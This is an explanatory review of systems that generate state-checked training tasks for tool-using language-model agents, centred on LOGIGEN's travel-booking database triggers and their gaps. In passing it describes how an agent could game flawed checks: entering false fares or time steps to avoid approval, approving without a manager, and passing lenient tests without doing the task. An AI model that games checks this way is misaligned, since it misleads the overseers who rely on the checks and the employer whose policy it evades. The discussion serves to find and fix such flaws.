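# Verified synthetic training data for tool-using agents: executable environments and state checks in place of LLM judges

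## What a state-checked training task is, and why it was proposed

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as functions that look up an order, cancel a booking or issue a refund. It works over several turns, often while talking with a user. Training such an agent requires many practice tasks and a way to tell whether each attempt succeeded. In a state-checked task, a program checks this by comparing the database records at the end of the attempt with a copy of what they should contain, so no second language model has to judge the attempt.

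The written policy is a set of business rules in natural language. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that generates training tasks, includes a full set of rules for an agent that books flights for employees' work trips. Only directors and vice-presidents may book outside economy class. A trip can have at most three active flight bookings. A fare above the limit for the employee's grade needs a manager's approval, unless a director or vice-president pays under 500 dollars or the departure is so close that the booking counts as an emergency.

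Suppose the employee is an ordinary staff member with a limit of 1,000 dollars who wants an economy seat that costs 1,200. The agent asks for a user ID and looks it up. It reads the limit from one table and finds the trip in another, summarizes the booking, waits for the employee to confirm, and inserts a row into the flight bookings table with the approval status "pending". The database then automatically adds a pending request to the approvals table. If the agent had marked the approval as "not required", a trigger would have rejected the insertion and returned an error. A trigger is a rule stored in the database that runs automatically before or after a write and can reject it.

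The environment is the program and database that execute the calls. Its state is everything stored in it at one moment, and a trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and results from one attempt. In this example, the final state differs from the initial state by two rows. The employee's "yes" is in the trajectory but not in the database, so comparing the initial and final states cannot show whether the agent asked for it.

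*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) gives the same loop in compact notation. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on everything it has seen so far. The action moves the environment from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and returns an observation. After the last step, $N$, a function $R(s_N, a_N)$ computes a reward from the final state and the agent's final answer. The agent never sees all of $s_t$, only what the user tells it and what its tool calls return.

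### What the verdict is for

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers use the verdict to select the trajectories a model learns to imitate. Zeng and colleagues, for example, had a stronger model attempt their tasks and kept only the attempts that ended in the right state. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model trains on its own attempts, and the verdict serves as the reward that determines which ones training reinforces.

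The two are closer than they look. Zhou and colleagues use REINFORCE, the most basic RL method of this family, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s_N,a_N)\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid \text{history})\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an action after the history so far. If $R$ can only be 0 or 1, every failed attempt drops out of the sum. What remains is the ordinary imitation objective on the successful attempts, which is SFT under another name. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL method behind LOGIGEN and several similar systems, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task, so there a failure also counts, as something to move away from.

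A wrong verdict therefore directly affects what the model learns. A false accept, where the checker passes a bad attempt, gives the model a mistake to copy. A false reject, where the checker fails a good attempt, wastes a good example under SFT and can teach the model to avoid a sound method under GRPO. People also can't read every attempt. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a second system for generating tasks, reports an average of 69 tool calls per task and uses the same state comparison to filter trajectories for SFT and compute rewards for RL.

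### How earlier checks go wrong

Fei and colleagues illustrate the trouble with earlier checks through one small request: change Alice's address.

The most basic check is whether the tool calls ran without error. An agent that updates Bob's address passes whether or not the user asked for that change, because Bob exists, the new address is well formed and the tool returns success. This check is useful for filtering out broken data, but it doesn't show whether the calls did what the user wanted.

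Reference matching is stricter. The developer stores a correct sequence of calls and gives credit when the agent's calls match it in name and arguments. This works for a request with one right call, such as asking for the weather in New York. But a task that takes several steps can usually be done correctly in several ways. An agent might find Alice by her email address where the stored solution searched by name, or read a record twice to be safe. The checker may fail these attempts even though the database ends up the same. In the flight example, the agent can look up the fare limit before or after it finds the trip, and the outcome is the same.

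A third approach replaces the stored calls with a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language. Usually a language model, called an LLM judge, reads the trajectory and applies the rubric to decide whether it succeeded. If the rubric requires only that Alice's address is now correct, an agent that corrects it but also overwrites Bob's will pass. The developer could add a criterion that nothing else may change, but the judge would then need snapshots of every table from before and after, and a short program can compare those snapshots without misreading anything.

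Zeng and colleagues argue that judges cause another problem when they supply rewards, because an agent can learn to produce convincing conversations without reliably making the right change in the database. The worry is reasonable, and they cite earlier work to support it. But they did not compare an agent trained on a judge's rewards with one trained on state rewards, so their results do not show how large the effect is in customer-service tasks.

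Comparing the whole final state with a target state gives the right result in all three address cases. A change to Bob's record is a mismatch whether or not Alice's was also updated, and the agent can reach the correct record by any route. However, somebody has to supply the correct target, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the check is only as reliable as the specification behind it. If the target is wrong, the check makes the same error every time, whereas a judge may err on one attempt and get the next one right.

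### Benchmarks that score the database

State checks were used to test agents before they were used to train them. According to Fei and colleagues, AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark for coding agents, checks lasting effects on stored data while allowing different solutions and catching unexpected changes. τ-bench, also from 2024, set the pattern for customer service tasks. Its retail and airline domains each have a database, a set of tools and a policy document for the agent. The agent talks with a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer and has private instructions. Success depends mainly on the final state of the database.

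According to Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), careful wording of those private instructions in *τ²-Bench*, the successor benchmark, helps to ensure that each task has a single path to a solution. Exact comparison needs something like this because, if the customer were happy with either of two flights, two different databases would be correct, and a checker with one target would fail every attempt that booked the other flight.

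A scorer can compute the target state each time it runs instead of storing it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, an October 2026 audit of an agent benchmark, describes a scoring function that resets the database, replays the reference solution and computes a hash of the result. The hash is a short fingerprint that can be compared with the fingerprint of the agent's database.

The checks have always covered more than database state, though. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that an attempt in the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench must pass both a database check and a check that the agent told the user what the user needed to know. The second check is needed when, for example, a customer only wants to confirm a flight time, because answering that question doesn't change the database.

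τ²-bench also added a telecom domain, where the customer can act as well as talk. The simulated user has 30 tools of its own for a mock phone, among them one that toggles airplane mode, and the agent must guide the user through the repair. Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small parts, each with a function that creates a fault, one or more calls that fix it, and assertions about the final state, for instance that the phone's service is connected. They list five possible criteria of success for a task: the database check, the communication check, assertions about the state, assertions in natural language about the conversation, and matching of actions. Telecom uses only the assertions about the state.

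Telecom therefore uses predicate checking, where code tests particular conditions and ignores the rest of the database. A predicate check accepts many good end states, but it can also miss damage that no condition covers, much as the one-line rubric missed Bob. So an overall τ²-bench score averages results from two rather different kinds of check.

A benchmark of this sort shows what a good training task looks like but contains few of them. The standard τ²-bench set has 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks, and a model trained on them can no longer be tested on them. The project has since added some support for training. The notes to its code, *tau2 bench*, describe an RL interface and separate training and test splits in every domain, but the splits only divide the few hundred existing tasks. The telecom parts can be combined into 2,285 tasks, though all of them are set in one small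 company with four customers and nine phone lines.

Writing more tasks by hand is slow, and Zhou and colleagues cite cost and labour as their reasons for having models generate them. Zeng and colleagues report over 20,000 generated tasks in more than 2,000 environments, and Fei and colleagues report 1,697 longer tasks in 544 environments. Hand-made tasks also need upkeep. The *tau2 bench* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, notes that the next release, τ³-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes.

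### Starting from the tool calls

Before these systems, the usual way to generate tasks in bulk was to write each request to fit a known answer. A developer takes a plausible sequence of tool calls, such as a balance check and a transfer, and asks a language model to write a request that would call for it, such as "Pay my bill". Barres and colleagues describe APIGen-MT, an earlier system that produced training data for τ-bench, as first creating blueprints of tool calls that depend on each other and then simulating a conversation around each blueprint.

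Zeng and colleagues make three objections to tool-first synthesis. First, text written around a list of calls is disconnected from execution, so it shows the model what a tool call looks like but not what happens when one fails. Second, call sequences chosen because they succeed contain few refusals, so the data has few examples of situations where an agent must negotiate or find another way, such as when a customer has insufficient funds or a fare needs approval. Third, the data includes no stored state against which to verify an attempt.

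The first and third objections apply to fewer systems than Zeng and colleagues suggest. In their own comparison of datasets, they class EnvScaler and AgentScaler as tool-first but report that both have executable simulators and state-based checks. StateForge is a stronger counterexample. It samples a workflow from a graph of tools, executes it, records what changed and only then writes the request. This is nearly the same tool-first order, yet StateForge has real execution and a full state check. Verification therefore depends much more on whether the calls were executed than on the order in which the calls and the request were written.

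The objection about selection is stronger. StateForge's targets also come from runs that worked, because it discards any workflow whose reference execution cannot be completed. Fei and colleagues compensate by adding trajectories in which something disturbs the environment and the agent must repair it. LOGIGEN instead sets the initial state of its databases close to the limits in the rules, where refusals are likely.

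### The task package, and who sees which part

Zeng and colleagues define a finished task as a package of five parts, $\langle \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{E}, s_{\text{origin}}, s_{\text{target}} \rangle$. The table lists these parts for the flight booking and shows access to them under LOGIGEN's training protocol.

| Part | In the flight example | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy, $\mathcal{P}$ | Rules on cabin class, quotas and approvals | The agent |
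| Task description, $\mathcal{I}$ | Who the employee is and what trip they want | The simulated user |
| Environment, $\mathcal{E}$ | Tables, triggers, tools and the program that runs them | The agent, through tools and their descriptions |
| Initial state, $s_{\text{origin}}$ | The trip exists, without the new flight | The agent, through queries |
| Target state, $s_{\text{target}}$ | The booking and its pending approval exist | The checker only |

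The target state is whatever the database contains at the end of a reference run, an execution made while the task is being built. At least one sequence of actions therefore reaches the target, whereas a target written without such a run might be unreachable.

A task description can be elaborate. In the sample that Zeng and colleagues print, the simulated user is a director preparing for a board meeting who wants a business-class flight for under 500 dollars added to an approved trip. The director does not know any flight codes and must ask for options. The director also wants a hotel for around 250 dollars but must not mention it until the flight is settled, as if it had slipped their mind. The description leaves out tool names, table structures and internal identifiers because they would reveal the solution.

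The LOGIGEN paper is inconsistent about whether the agent sees the task description. The section on task generation lists the description among the agent's inputs, but in the training protocol only the simulated user receives it, and the agent has to learn the task by talking to the user. The second arrangement fits the rest of the design better, because an agent that had already read about the hotel would not need to wait for the request.

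StateForge defines a task slightly differently, as $(E, q^*, S_0, \Delta)$, where $q^*$ is the task description and $\Delta$ is the difference between the initial state $S_0$ and the state at the end of the reference run. Together, $S_0$ and $\Delta$ determine the target state. The tuple has no separate element for a written policy, because the environment $E$ contains the business rules. The agent receives the description directly, either all at once or in stages. Both systems hide the target from the agent so that it can't simply copy it.

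To build such a package, developers start with the environment, because they can't execute a reference run until the rules run as code. Next they generate tasks, and then they write the rules for comparing states, which have to allow for harmless differences such as a randomly assigned booking number. They also need to test the checker and the simulated user before they trust the verdicts and begin SFT and RL. After training, they test the agent on tasks from outside the training set, for which both LOGIGEN and StateForge use τ²-bench.

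## Turning a written policy into an environment that enforces it

An environment enforces a rule if it refuses any tool call that would break the rule. In LOGIGEN, a language model that Zeng and colleagues call the Architect turns a few sentences about a business into a database that rejects forbidden writes. They describe this as compiling the policy, which slightly overstates how reliable the process is. The Architect writes the policy and then writes code for it without the fixed translation rules a compiler follows, and it can make mistakes in either step.

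### From five seed rules to fifteen triggers

The seed for the corporate travel example is a two-sentence description of a booking portal and five rules:

- A flight over 1,000 dollars needs a manager's approval before anyone issues the ticket.
- Directors and above may book business class, and everyone else flies economy.
- A booking made fewer than three steps before departure gets a "policy violation" flag. A step is one tick of a simulated clock.
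- A hotel must be on the preferred list to be fully reimbursable.
- Every booking needs a trip purpose.

Zeng and colleagues first ask the Architect to plan how to make these rules more demanding, with conditions that depend on several variables, permissions that depend on a person's role, and irreversible changes. They expect that skipping this step would produce a shallow application that only stores and edits records.

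Next it writes the policy document. For the travel portal, the document covers six transactions, from creating a trip to processing an approval, and lists the preconditions, parameters, automatic consequences and possible errors of each. Much of the policy is not in the seed, including the limit of three flights and two hotels per trip, the halved refund for late cancellations, and the rule that managers cannot approve their own travel.

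The Architect then turns the policy into database tables, nine in the travel example. The table definitions enforce some rules by restricting what a column can hold. For instance, a flight booking's status must be one of four words, and each booking must belong to an existing trip. Rules that depend on other tables, or on what a record looked like before a change, go into triggers, of which the travel example has fifteen.

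After each stage, a second language model, the Verifier, compares the new tables or triggers with the document they came from, using a checklist derived from the policy. It also runs the definitions in SQLite, the small database engine that LOGIGEN uses, and accepts them only if they load without errors. When it finds a problem, it writes a structured report and the Architect tries again. Loading the definitions is a fairly weak test, because triggers that load without errors may still fail to block the bookings they should.

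The Architect succeeds in 68.5% of cases, at an average cost of 1.22 yuan (about 17 US cents). Triggers are the hard part, taking an average of ten turns and 0.77 yuan, compared with 2.7 turns and 0.09 yuan for the policy document.

### Rejections, side effects and error messages

Triggers that run before a write reject it if it violates the policy. For example, an employee who cancels within two steps of booking gets a full refund, and one who cancels later gets half. The agent has to calculate the refund and submit the amount with the cancellation. A trigger repeats the calculation and blocks the cancellation if the amounts differ.

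Triggers that run after a write make further changes, such as adding the pending approval request in the flight example. When the request's status later changes to "approved", another trigger copies the decision to the booking and normally marks the flight as ticketed. The agent can't forget these steps because the triggers perform them.

Raw database errors can be cryptic, so LOGIGEN converts each one into a structured error with four fields: a code, a message, the violated rule and a hint. If an agent marks an expensive flight as needing no approval, the raw error already includes the fix, which is to set the approval status to "pending". The error for a wrong refund includes the correct amount, so an agent can sometimes get a calculation right on the second attempt by copying the answer.

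The agent has a query tool for each of the nine tables, insert and update tools for four of them, and a tool that transfers the user to a human. The tool descriptions list the conditions that triggers will check and the changes they will make. Zeng and colleagues include the automatic changes so that the agent does not repeat them. In the travel example, an agent that didn't know about the automatic approval request might add one itself. No printed trigger would stop it, and the database would have an extra row.

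### One rule from sentence to SQL

The approval rule becomes much more detailed between the seed sentence and the finished code. The seed requires approval for any flight over 1,000 dollars. In the policy, the limit varies by company and by the employee's grade, and the Architect has added two waivers, one for senior staff on cheap flights and one for emergencies. An emergency booking is one made fewer than three steps before departure.

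Let $c$ be the fare, $L$ the employee's limit, $b$ the step at which the booking is made and $d$ the step of departure. Approval is needed when

$$A = (c > L)\;\wedge\;\neg(\text{senior} \wedge c < 500)\;\wedge\;\neg(d-b<3)$$

is true, where "senior" means a director or vice-president. The SQL uses this condition in two triggers, which work as follows:

```
before inserting a flight booking:
    if A is true and the approval status is not "pending": reject
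    if A is false and the approval status is "pending": reject

after inserting it:
    set the violation flag to 1 if d - b < 3, otherwise to 0
    if A is true: add a pending request to the approvals table
```

The staff member in the earlier example has a limit of 1,000 dollars, and the fare is 1,200. If the agent books at step 10 for a departure at step 20, $A$ is true and the booking must be "pending". If the flight instead leaves at step 12, only two steps after booking, $A$ is false. The agent must then mark the approval as "not required", and the database rejects the booking if the agent asks for approval.

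So far the SQL follows the policy, but the policy itself is odd. The waiver for senior staff has no effect unless their limit is below 500 dollars. With a limit of 1,000 dollars, the waiver would matter only for a fare that was both above 1,000 and below 500.

The emergency waiver is a bigger change. Under the seed rules, the system records a late booking as a violation. Under the compiled policy it still does, but the lateness also exempts the booking from approval. A 5,000-dollar flight booked two steps before departure therefore no longer needs a manager's approval. A real company might want an exception for emergencies, but nothing in the seed provides for one.

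The code that handles approvals still partly reflects the original meaning, because it won't automatically ticket a flight that carries the violation flag. That condition rarely matters, because the database doesn't create approval requests for late bookings.

The Verifier may have been unable to detect this change, which occurred between the seed and the policy. The comparisons Zeng and colleagues describe start with the policy, then move to the tables and the triggers.

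### Where the printed code falls short of the policy

In some places, the triggers also don't do what the policy requires. The following points assume that the Python program around the database adds no checks and that the update tools let the agent set any column.

The clearest gap is in the limit of three flights per trip. A trigger checks a stored count of the trip's bookings before each insertion and rejects the new booking if the count is already three. But no printed trigger raises the count when a booking is added. The only trigger that updates the count runs when an existing booking changes status, for example when a flight is ticketed or cancelled.

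Suppose an agent makes five bookings on a new trip. The count stays at zero, so all five go through, even though the quota is three. If the agent then tries to cancel one, the database recounts, finds four active bookings and tries to store that number in a column that allows at most three, so the whole cancellation fails. The hotel quota has the same flaw.

This also explains why a correct booking in the earlier example changed only two rows, one for the flight and one for the approval request. If the code followed the policy, the booking would also increase the count in the trip's row.

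The policy requires an approver to be an active manager or someone more senior, and not the traveller. The trigger checks these conditions only if the update names an approver. An agent can leave that field empty and set the request to "approved", and the database will then mark an ordinary pending flight as ticketed.

The agent may not even need the approvals table, because no printed trigger stops it from changing a pending booking's status directly to "ticketed" while the approval is outstanding. The triggers check that the agent has labelled the booking correctly, but the SQL doesn't enforce one part of the original rule, that a manager must approve an expensive flight before anyone issues the ticket.

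The cabin rule has a similar gap. A trigger blocks a staff member's business-class booking at insertion, but nothing repeats the check on later updates, so an agent could book economy and then change the class to business. The agent could do this even after ticketing, when the policy forbids any modification, because the trigger that protects ticketed flights covers the status, the fare and the two time steps but not the class.

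This is one environment out of more than 2,000, so it provides little evidence of how common such errors are, but Zeng and colleagues chose it as the example to print. The flaws also carry over into the training task, because the reference run that produces the target state uses the same triggers.

### Rules that a trigger cannot check

A trigger can read the record before and after a change and the other tables in the database, but not the conversation. This largely determines which rules a database can enforce, as the table shows for the travel policy.

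| Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Only senior staff may book outside economy | Trigger, at insertion only |
| A trip needs a purpose | Trigger, which checks that the field isn't empty |
| Refunds follow the two-step rule | Trigger, which recalculates the amount |
| Nobody may cancel a ticketed flight | Trigger |
| Nobody may delete records or edit employee profiles | The agent has no tool for it |
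| Verify the user's identity | Instructions to the agent |
| Summarize each change and wait for a "yes" | Instructions to the agent |
| Don't invent policies, vendors or user details | Mostly instructions to the agent |
| Offer to escalate disputes to a human | Instructions, plus a transfer tool |

Withholding a tool is the most reliable way to enforce a rule. LOGIGEN gives agents no delete tool, so the ban on deletion would hold even if every trigger were wrong. Instead, agents cancel a booking by changing its status.

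Identity is harder to check because the database can confirm that a user ID belongs to an active employee, but not that the person in the conversation is that employee. A separate login system would have to fill in a "verified" column, since a value written by the agent would only record the agent's claim.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, Agent World Model, generates tasks that begin after login and leaves authentication fields out of its databases. They argue that people usually handle login themselves in real settings, but acknowledge that this training doesn't directly teach the agent to respect access controls.

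The database can only partly enforce the ban on invention. It rejects a hotel vendor that doesn't exist, because vendors have their own table. But none of the nine tables lists flights and fares, so the database accepts the flight code and price the agent supplies without checking that they're real. This is a problem for the sample task, in which a director asks the agent what flights are available.

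Rules that look fully enforceable can also fail, because a trigger can apply a rule correctly and still reach the wrong result if the agent supplies the facts. The approval condition $A$ depends on the employee's grade and limit, which the agent can't edit, but also on the fare and the two time steps, which the agent enters. An agent that enters a 1,200-dollar fare as 999 avoids the approval requirement. So does one that enters a booking step close to the departure, because no table holds the current time to check it against. The refund rule likewise depends on a cancellation step that the agent enters.

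A table of flights with fixed fares and a clock that the agent can't write to would fix both problems. This approach wouldn't work for confirmation or honest conversation, because no extra table would show whether the user really agreed.

### Putting the rules in the tools instead

The main alternative is to write the rules into the functions that agents call. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Python classes. A language model plans the environment's stored data, rules and tools. The data become attributes of a class, and each tool becomes a method that should check the relevant rules before it changes anything. The model is instructed to leave the rules as comments in the class definition, so any enforcement depends on the methods it writes afterwards.

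The environments have 18.6 tools and 4.6 rules on average. The agent receives the rules in the environment's documentation as well.

Song and colleagues test behaviour much more heavily than LOGIGEN's Verifier appears to. One language model sends 100 calls to each environment without seeing the code. Some of these calls should fail, such as a request to delete a file that doesn't exist. Another model looks at the tool's source code, the result and the change in state, and decides whether the tool behaved properly. They discard environments that score below 0.85, which left 191 of 266 candidates.

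An environment still passes the threshold if 15 of its 100 test calls went wrong, and a language model judges the calls. Type and attribute errors were the most common failures, followed by inconsistent handling of state. An environment costs $1.02 on average, of which about 77 cents goes to testing and 25 cents to writing the program.

Fei and colleagues also write StateForge's rules in Python, but they give each tool a contract that specifies its arguments, what it returns, whether it may write, which parts of the state it may change and when it must fail. They then run sequences of calls and record the state before and after each call. A tool that should only read must leave the state unchanged. A tool that writes must stay within its declared scope, except for consequences listed in the contract. A call that breaks a business rule must fail explicitly.

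When a test fails, the system repairs the code and tests the affected behaviour again. It discards environments that it can't repair. Fei and colleagues note that the checks establish consistency only for the interactions tested.

This kind of test could have exposed LOGIGEN's quota problem. The contract for booking a flight would list an increase in the count among its effects, but the recorded states would show that the count hadn't changed.

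Agent World Model combines Python tools with a SQLite database. Its order of work is unusual, because it writes ten user tasks for each scenario first and treats them as the requirements for the software. A language model then designs tables to support those tasks, fills them with sample data, specifies the tools and writes the code. The final stage produces code that extracts evidence of success for a language model to judge. Wang and colleagues report these figures with GPT-5 as the generator:

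| Stage | Success rate (%) | Cost per 100 samples (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | – | 0.43 |
| Tasks | – | 0.56 |
| Database tables | 88.3 | 3.59 |
| Sample data | 88.2 | 13.75 |
| Tool specifications | – | 23.74 |
| Environment code | 86.8 | 12.81 |
| Verification code | – | 2.21 |
| Total | – | 57.09 |

That is roughly 57 cents per environment, including its tasks and data. The most expensive stage is specifying the tools. Wang and colleagues added this stage because asking a model for thousands of lines of code at once often gave inconsistent interfaces. The finished environments average about 2,000 lines and 35 tools.

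The costs aren't directly comparable with those of the other systems. LOGIGEN's 1.22 yuan reflects the low price of DeepSeek-V3.2, and neither that figure nor EnvScaler's one-dollar cost covers sample data or tasks. LOGIGEN's Architect uses about 580,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per environment, while EnvScaler uses about 1.8 million, nearly all of them for testing.

Success in the table means only that the code ran. If a component fails, the system gives the model a summary of the error and asks for a new version, up to five times. It accepts an error rate of up to 10% in the tables and sample data. For the environment code, it checks that the server starts and can list its tools. If every retry fails, the system keeps the best attempt and continues.

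Wang and colleagues then asked two language models to look for bugs in 100 of the environments. GPT-5.1 found at least one in 74% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in 83%. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5 as the generator raised the rate at which environment code ran successfully from 86.8% to 99%, but 89% of the resulting environments had bugs.

Many of these bugs are minor, and only about 4% of attempts during training hit an environment error. EnvScaler did no better, with bugs in 83% to 88% of its environments. The models judged that bugs or other faults blocked about half of its tasks, compared with 12% to 14% for Agent World Model. Song and colleagues had also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade their environments, and it gave them high scores. Both results can be true, because a program can be good on average and still contain a bug that ruins a particular task. But each team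 was evaluating its own system, and I put more weight on the bug counts than on the general scores.

### Is the database a safer place for rules?

Zeng and colleagues argue that rules inside functions are brittle. If the programmer forgets a check in one function, or writes it differently in another, the environment may allow a forbidden change. A database trigger is attached to the table, so it runs no matter which tool changes the data.

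The argument is sound, though limited. A travel system might have separate tools for booking a seat, changing a flight and upgrading a passenger. All of them can affect the cabin class, so a rule kept in functions needs a check in each one, while a single well-placed database trigger can cover them all. The database also cancels a rejected write completely, whereas a Python function may change one value and then fail before changing the next.

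But a trigger only runs on the events its author listed. The travel example checks the cabin class on insertion but not on update, the same kind of omission Zeng and colleagues warn about in functions. Triggers don't eliminate duplication either. The SQL states the approval condition three times, so someone editing it later could easily change one copy and miss the others.

LOGIGEN's choice of tools also makes its triggers harder to write. Zeng and colleagues deliberately provide general insert and update tools to give the agent as much freedom as possible in planning, so each trigger must cover every column that an agent might change. A narrow tool avoids much of this work. In one of StateForge's hotel environments, for example, the cancellation tool takes only a booking ID and a user ID, so the agent cannot alter the price in the same call.

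The two layers can conflict. When Wang and colleagues inspected bugs in Agent World Model by hand, 14% came from operations that conflicted with database constraints, such as a tool trying to insert a duplicate where the table required unique values. The constraint protects the data but may leave the agent with a tool that doesn't work.

Zeng and colleagues report no experiment that moves the rules from triggers to functions while keeping the tasks fixed. Their models outperform those trained with EnvScaler, but the two systems also differ in their tasks, training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the triggers. The argument for triggers is based on how databases work, and it covers only one type of mistake, forgetting a check in one of several tools that write to the same table. Triggers don't help if the language model misunderstood a rule or left it out.

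Testing is more effective against those mistakes, and developers can test triggers the way Song and colleagues test functions. Three useful tests for the travel portal would be to book a fourth flight, approve a request without naming a manager, and move an economy passenger to business class. The policy forbids all three, but the printed triggers appear to allow them.

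## Generating tasks whose target state can be reached

A target taken from a reference run is reachable because the run is itself one solution. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that results when tool call $a$ runs in state $s$. A reference run with the calls $a_1,\dots,a_n$ then gives

$$s_1 = T(s_{\text{origin}}, a_1),\quad s_2 = T(s_1, a_2),\quad \dots,\quad s_{\text{target}} = T(s_{n-1}, a_n).$$

An agent that starts from the same data and repeats these calls will always end in $s_{\text{target}}$. A target written without running any calls might show a ticketed flight as cancelled, which the travel database never allows.

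The guarantee fails if the environment doesn't restart from the same data. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), a coding model built copies of 149 real websites, each with its own database, so that agents could practise without touching the originals. A language model writes each task together with a short validation program that queries the copied site directly. In one task, the agent must sort apartment listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the first one. The program runs the same search, and its result becomes the expected answer.

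Four graduate students checked a small sample of these tasks and judged 90% of them executable, but the automatic checker gave the right verdict on only 76%. The most common cause of wrong verdicts was that resetting a site's database didn't preserve the random seeds behind its data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. Chae and colleagues report that rerunning the validation programs reliably exposes and fixes these errors.

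Even with a perfect reset, a reference run shows only that the target state is reachable, not that it matches the request. Suppose a user asks to cancel a hotel booking, and the model carrying out the reference run also cancels the flight. The target state then has both cancelled, so an agent that cancels only the hotel fails the check, and training pushes it towards cancelling flights that nobody mentioned.

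### Starting one step from a limit

In LOGIGEN, a language model called the Set Designer fills the database after the Architect builds it. If a rule caps something at $N$, the Set Designer starts it at $N-1$. The travel policy allows three flights per trip, so a trip might start with two. The next booking should succeed and the one after it should fail. For rules without a number, the Set Designer looks for states that are one valid action away from a violation.

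It then adds options that make the choice harder. Some are plausible but wrong, some are nearly interchangeable, some force a trade-off, and some are irrelevant records that the agent has to search through. The users vary too. One may want something their grade doesn't allow, and another may know very little or already be at a limit.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this approach relies on the policy having limits that a task can reach, such as small whole numbers (a cap of three flights, for example, but not 10,000). The Set Designer succeeds 72.8% of the time, takes 41 turns on average and costs 1.61 yuan (about 22 US cents), more than the Architect.

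Starting a task near a limit also makes trigger errors more likely to affect it. In the printed travel environment, the quota error means that a trip's stored count stays at two if it starts there, so the database accepts a fourth flight as well as a third. If the reference run books the fourth flight, the target state is reachable but breaks the policy.

### Finding a task through conversation

LOGIGEN's third component, the Explorer, produces the reference run through a conversation between two language models, the Client and the Consultant. The Client has a goal, but only the Consultant uses the tools. The Consultant can also read the policy and the database.

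The Consultant first looks at the current data and proposes possible goals. The Client picks one and asks questions, such as which option is cheapest. The Client chooses an option by description, and the Consultant finds the matching identifier and tries the operation. If the database accepts it, the Consultant summarizes the result and suggests next steps. If not, the Consultant explains why and offers alternatives. When the conversation ends, the contents of the database become the target state.

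Zeng and colleagues have the Client make vague requests, add demands and change its mind so that conversations don't follow a script. But LOGIGEN has no delete tool, so if the Client books one flight and then switches to another, the first booking stays in the database as a cancelled row. If the final task description mentions only the second flight, an agent that books it straight away will end up one row short and fail.

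The last step turns the conversation into a task description. It keeps what the user wants and could know, and removes the procedure that led to the solution. This can also remove details the agent needs to reach the target state. In the director's task of booking a hotel and a flight that costs under 500 dollars, the database lists neither flights nor hotel prices, so the Consultant must have supplied a flight code and two prices itself. An agent that enters a different code and a fare of 450 dollars could meet the director's request and still miss the target, because LOGIGEN's comparison ignores automatic IDs and timestamps but not flight codes or prices.

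Across the whole pipeline, the Explorer succeeds 99.3% of the time, while the teacher model that later produces the training trajectories succeeds 74.2% of the time. Some of the teacher's failures are presumably real mistakes on hard tasks, and others may come from descriptions that don't determine the target. Zeng and colleagues don't separate the two, so these figures don't show how often a description leaves the target undetermined.

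### Sampling a workflow and auditing the request

StateForge starts from a graph of tools. An arrow from one tool to another means the first can supply an argument, identify a record or establish a condition that the second needs. In a shop, for example, searching for an order gives its ID, and reading its status shows whether the agent may cancel it. Fei and colleagues remove any arrows that the tool interfaces or business rules don't support, so a language model isn't free to invent them.

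The system then samples workflows from the graph. It finds long chains with a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as a set limit, and adds variety with random walks. Each workflow must include at least one tool that changes data, and the system filters out workflows that overlap too much with others.

Next, the system generates an initial state with the records the workflow needs and runs the calls in order. Every argument must come from an earlier result, a stated parameter of the workflow or the initial data. If a call fails, the system may try to repair its arguments, but it discards the workflow if that fails. A task generator then writes the request from the resulting difference, $\Delta$, the initial state and the record of the run.

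The audit compares the request with the target in both directions. Let $Q$ be the set of changes that the request requires, and $C$ the further changes that necessarily follow from them under the environment's rules. The audit's two conditions amount to

$$Q \subseteq \Delta \subseteq Q \cup C.$$

For a request to book the 1,200-dollar flight from the earlier example, $Q$ contains the booking and $C$ contains the approval request that the database adds. A target with both rows passes. The first inclusion would fail if the request also included a hotel and the target had no hotel booking, and the second would fail if the target had a hotel booking that nobody requested.

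Fei and colleagues require every bookkeeping change in the target, such as an updated counter or log, to be unavoidable under the environment's rules. A change that merely happened in the reference run doesn't qualify, because an agent could do the job properly without causing it. The audit also covers references to records. If the request describes an order by its properties, those properties must identify the order in the target, and the agent must be able to find them. Tasks that fail are rejected or rebuilt and audited again.

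LOGIGEN has no comparable audit between writing the description and using the target. But the audit relies on a judgement about what a sentence requires, so errors can enter at this step even though the later state check is exact.

### Writing a test along with the task

Zhou and colleagues have a language model write the checker as part of the task. The model first explores the environment with the same tools the agent will have, for example by looking up a customer's orders. It then writes an instruction and, in code, a test function, a solution and at least three failing cases.

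In one retail example, a customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one and cancel another order. The test looks up both orders and checks the new item, the payment method and the cancellation. The failing cases contain the wrong replacement or a charge to the wrong card. The target is a set of conditions instead of a complete database, and running the solution shows that an agent can meet them.

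Before each trial, an automatic checker resets the database. If anything fails, the model receives the error and can revise its task. Zhou and colleagues measured how many tasks passed as they added parts, using Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model:

| Parts of the task | Filter | Tasks that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and test | The test runs | 47.7 |
| Solution added | The solution also passes the test | 9.5 |
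| Failing cases added | The failing cases also fail it | 5.2 |

One of the researchers then read 50 attempts at retail tasks from each version. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist, but it increased the number of false accepts. Some tests were so lenient that an agent could pass without doing anything, and the filter made these tests more common.

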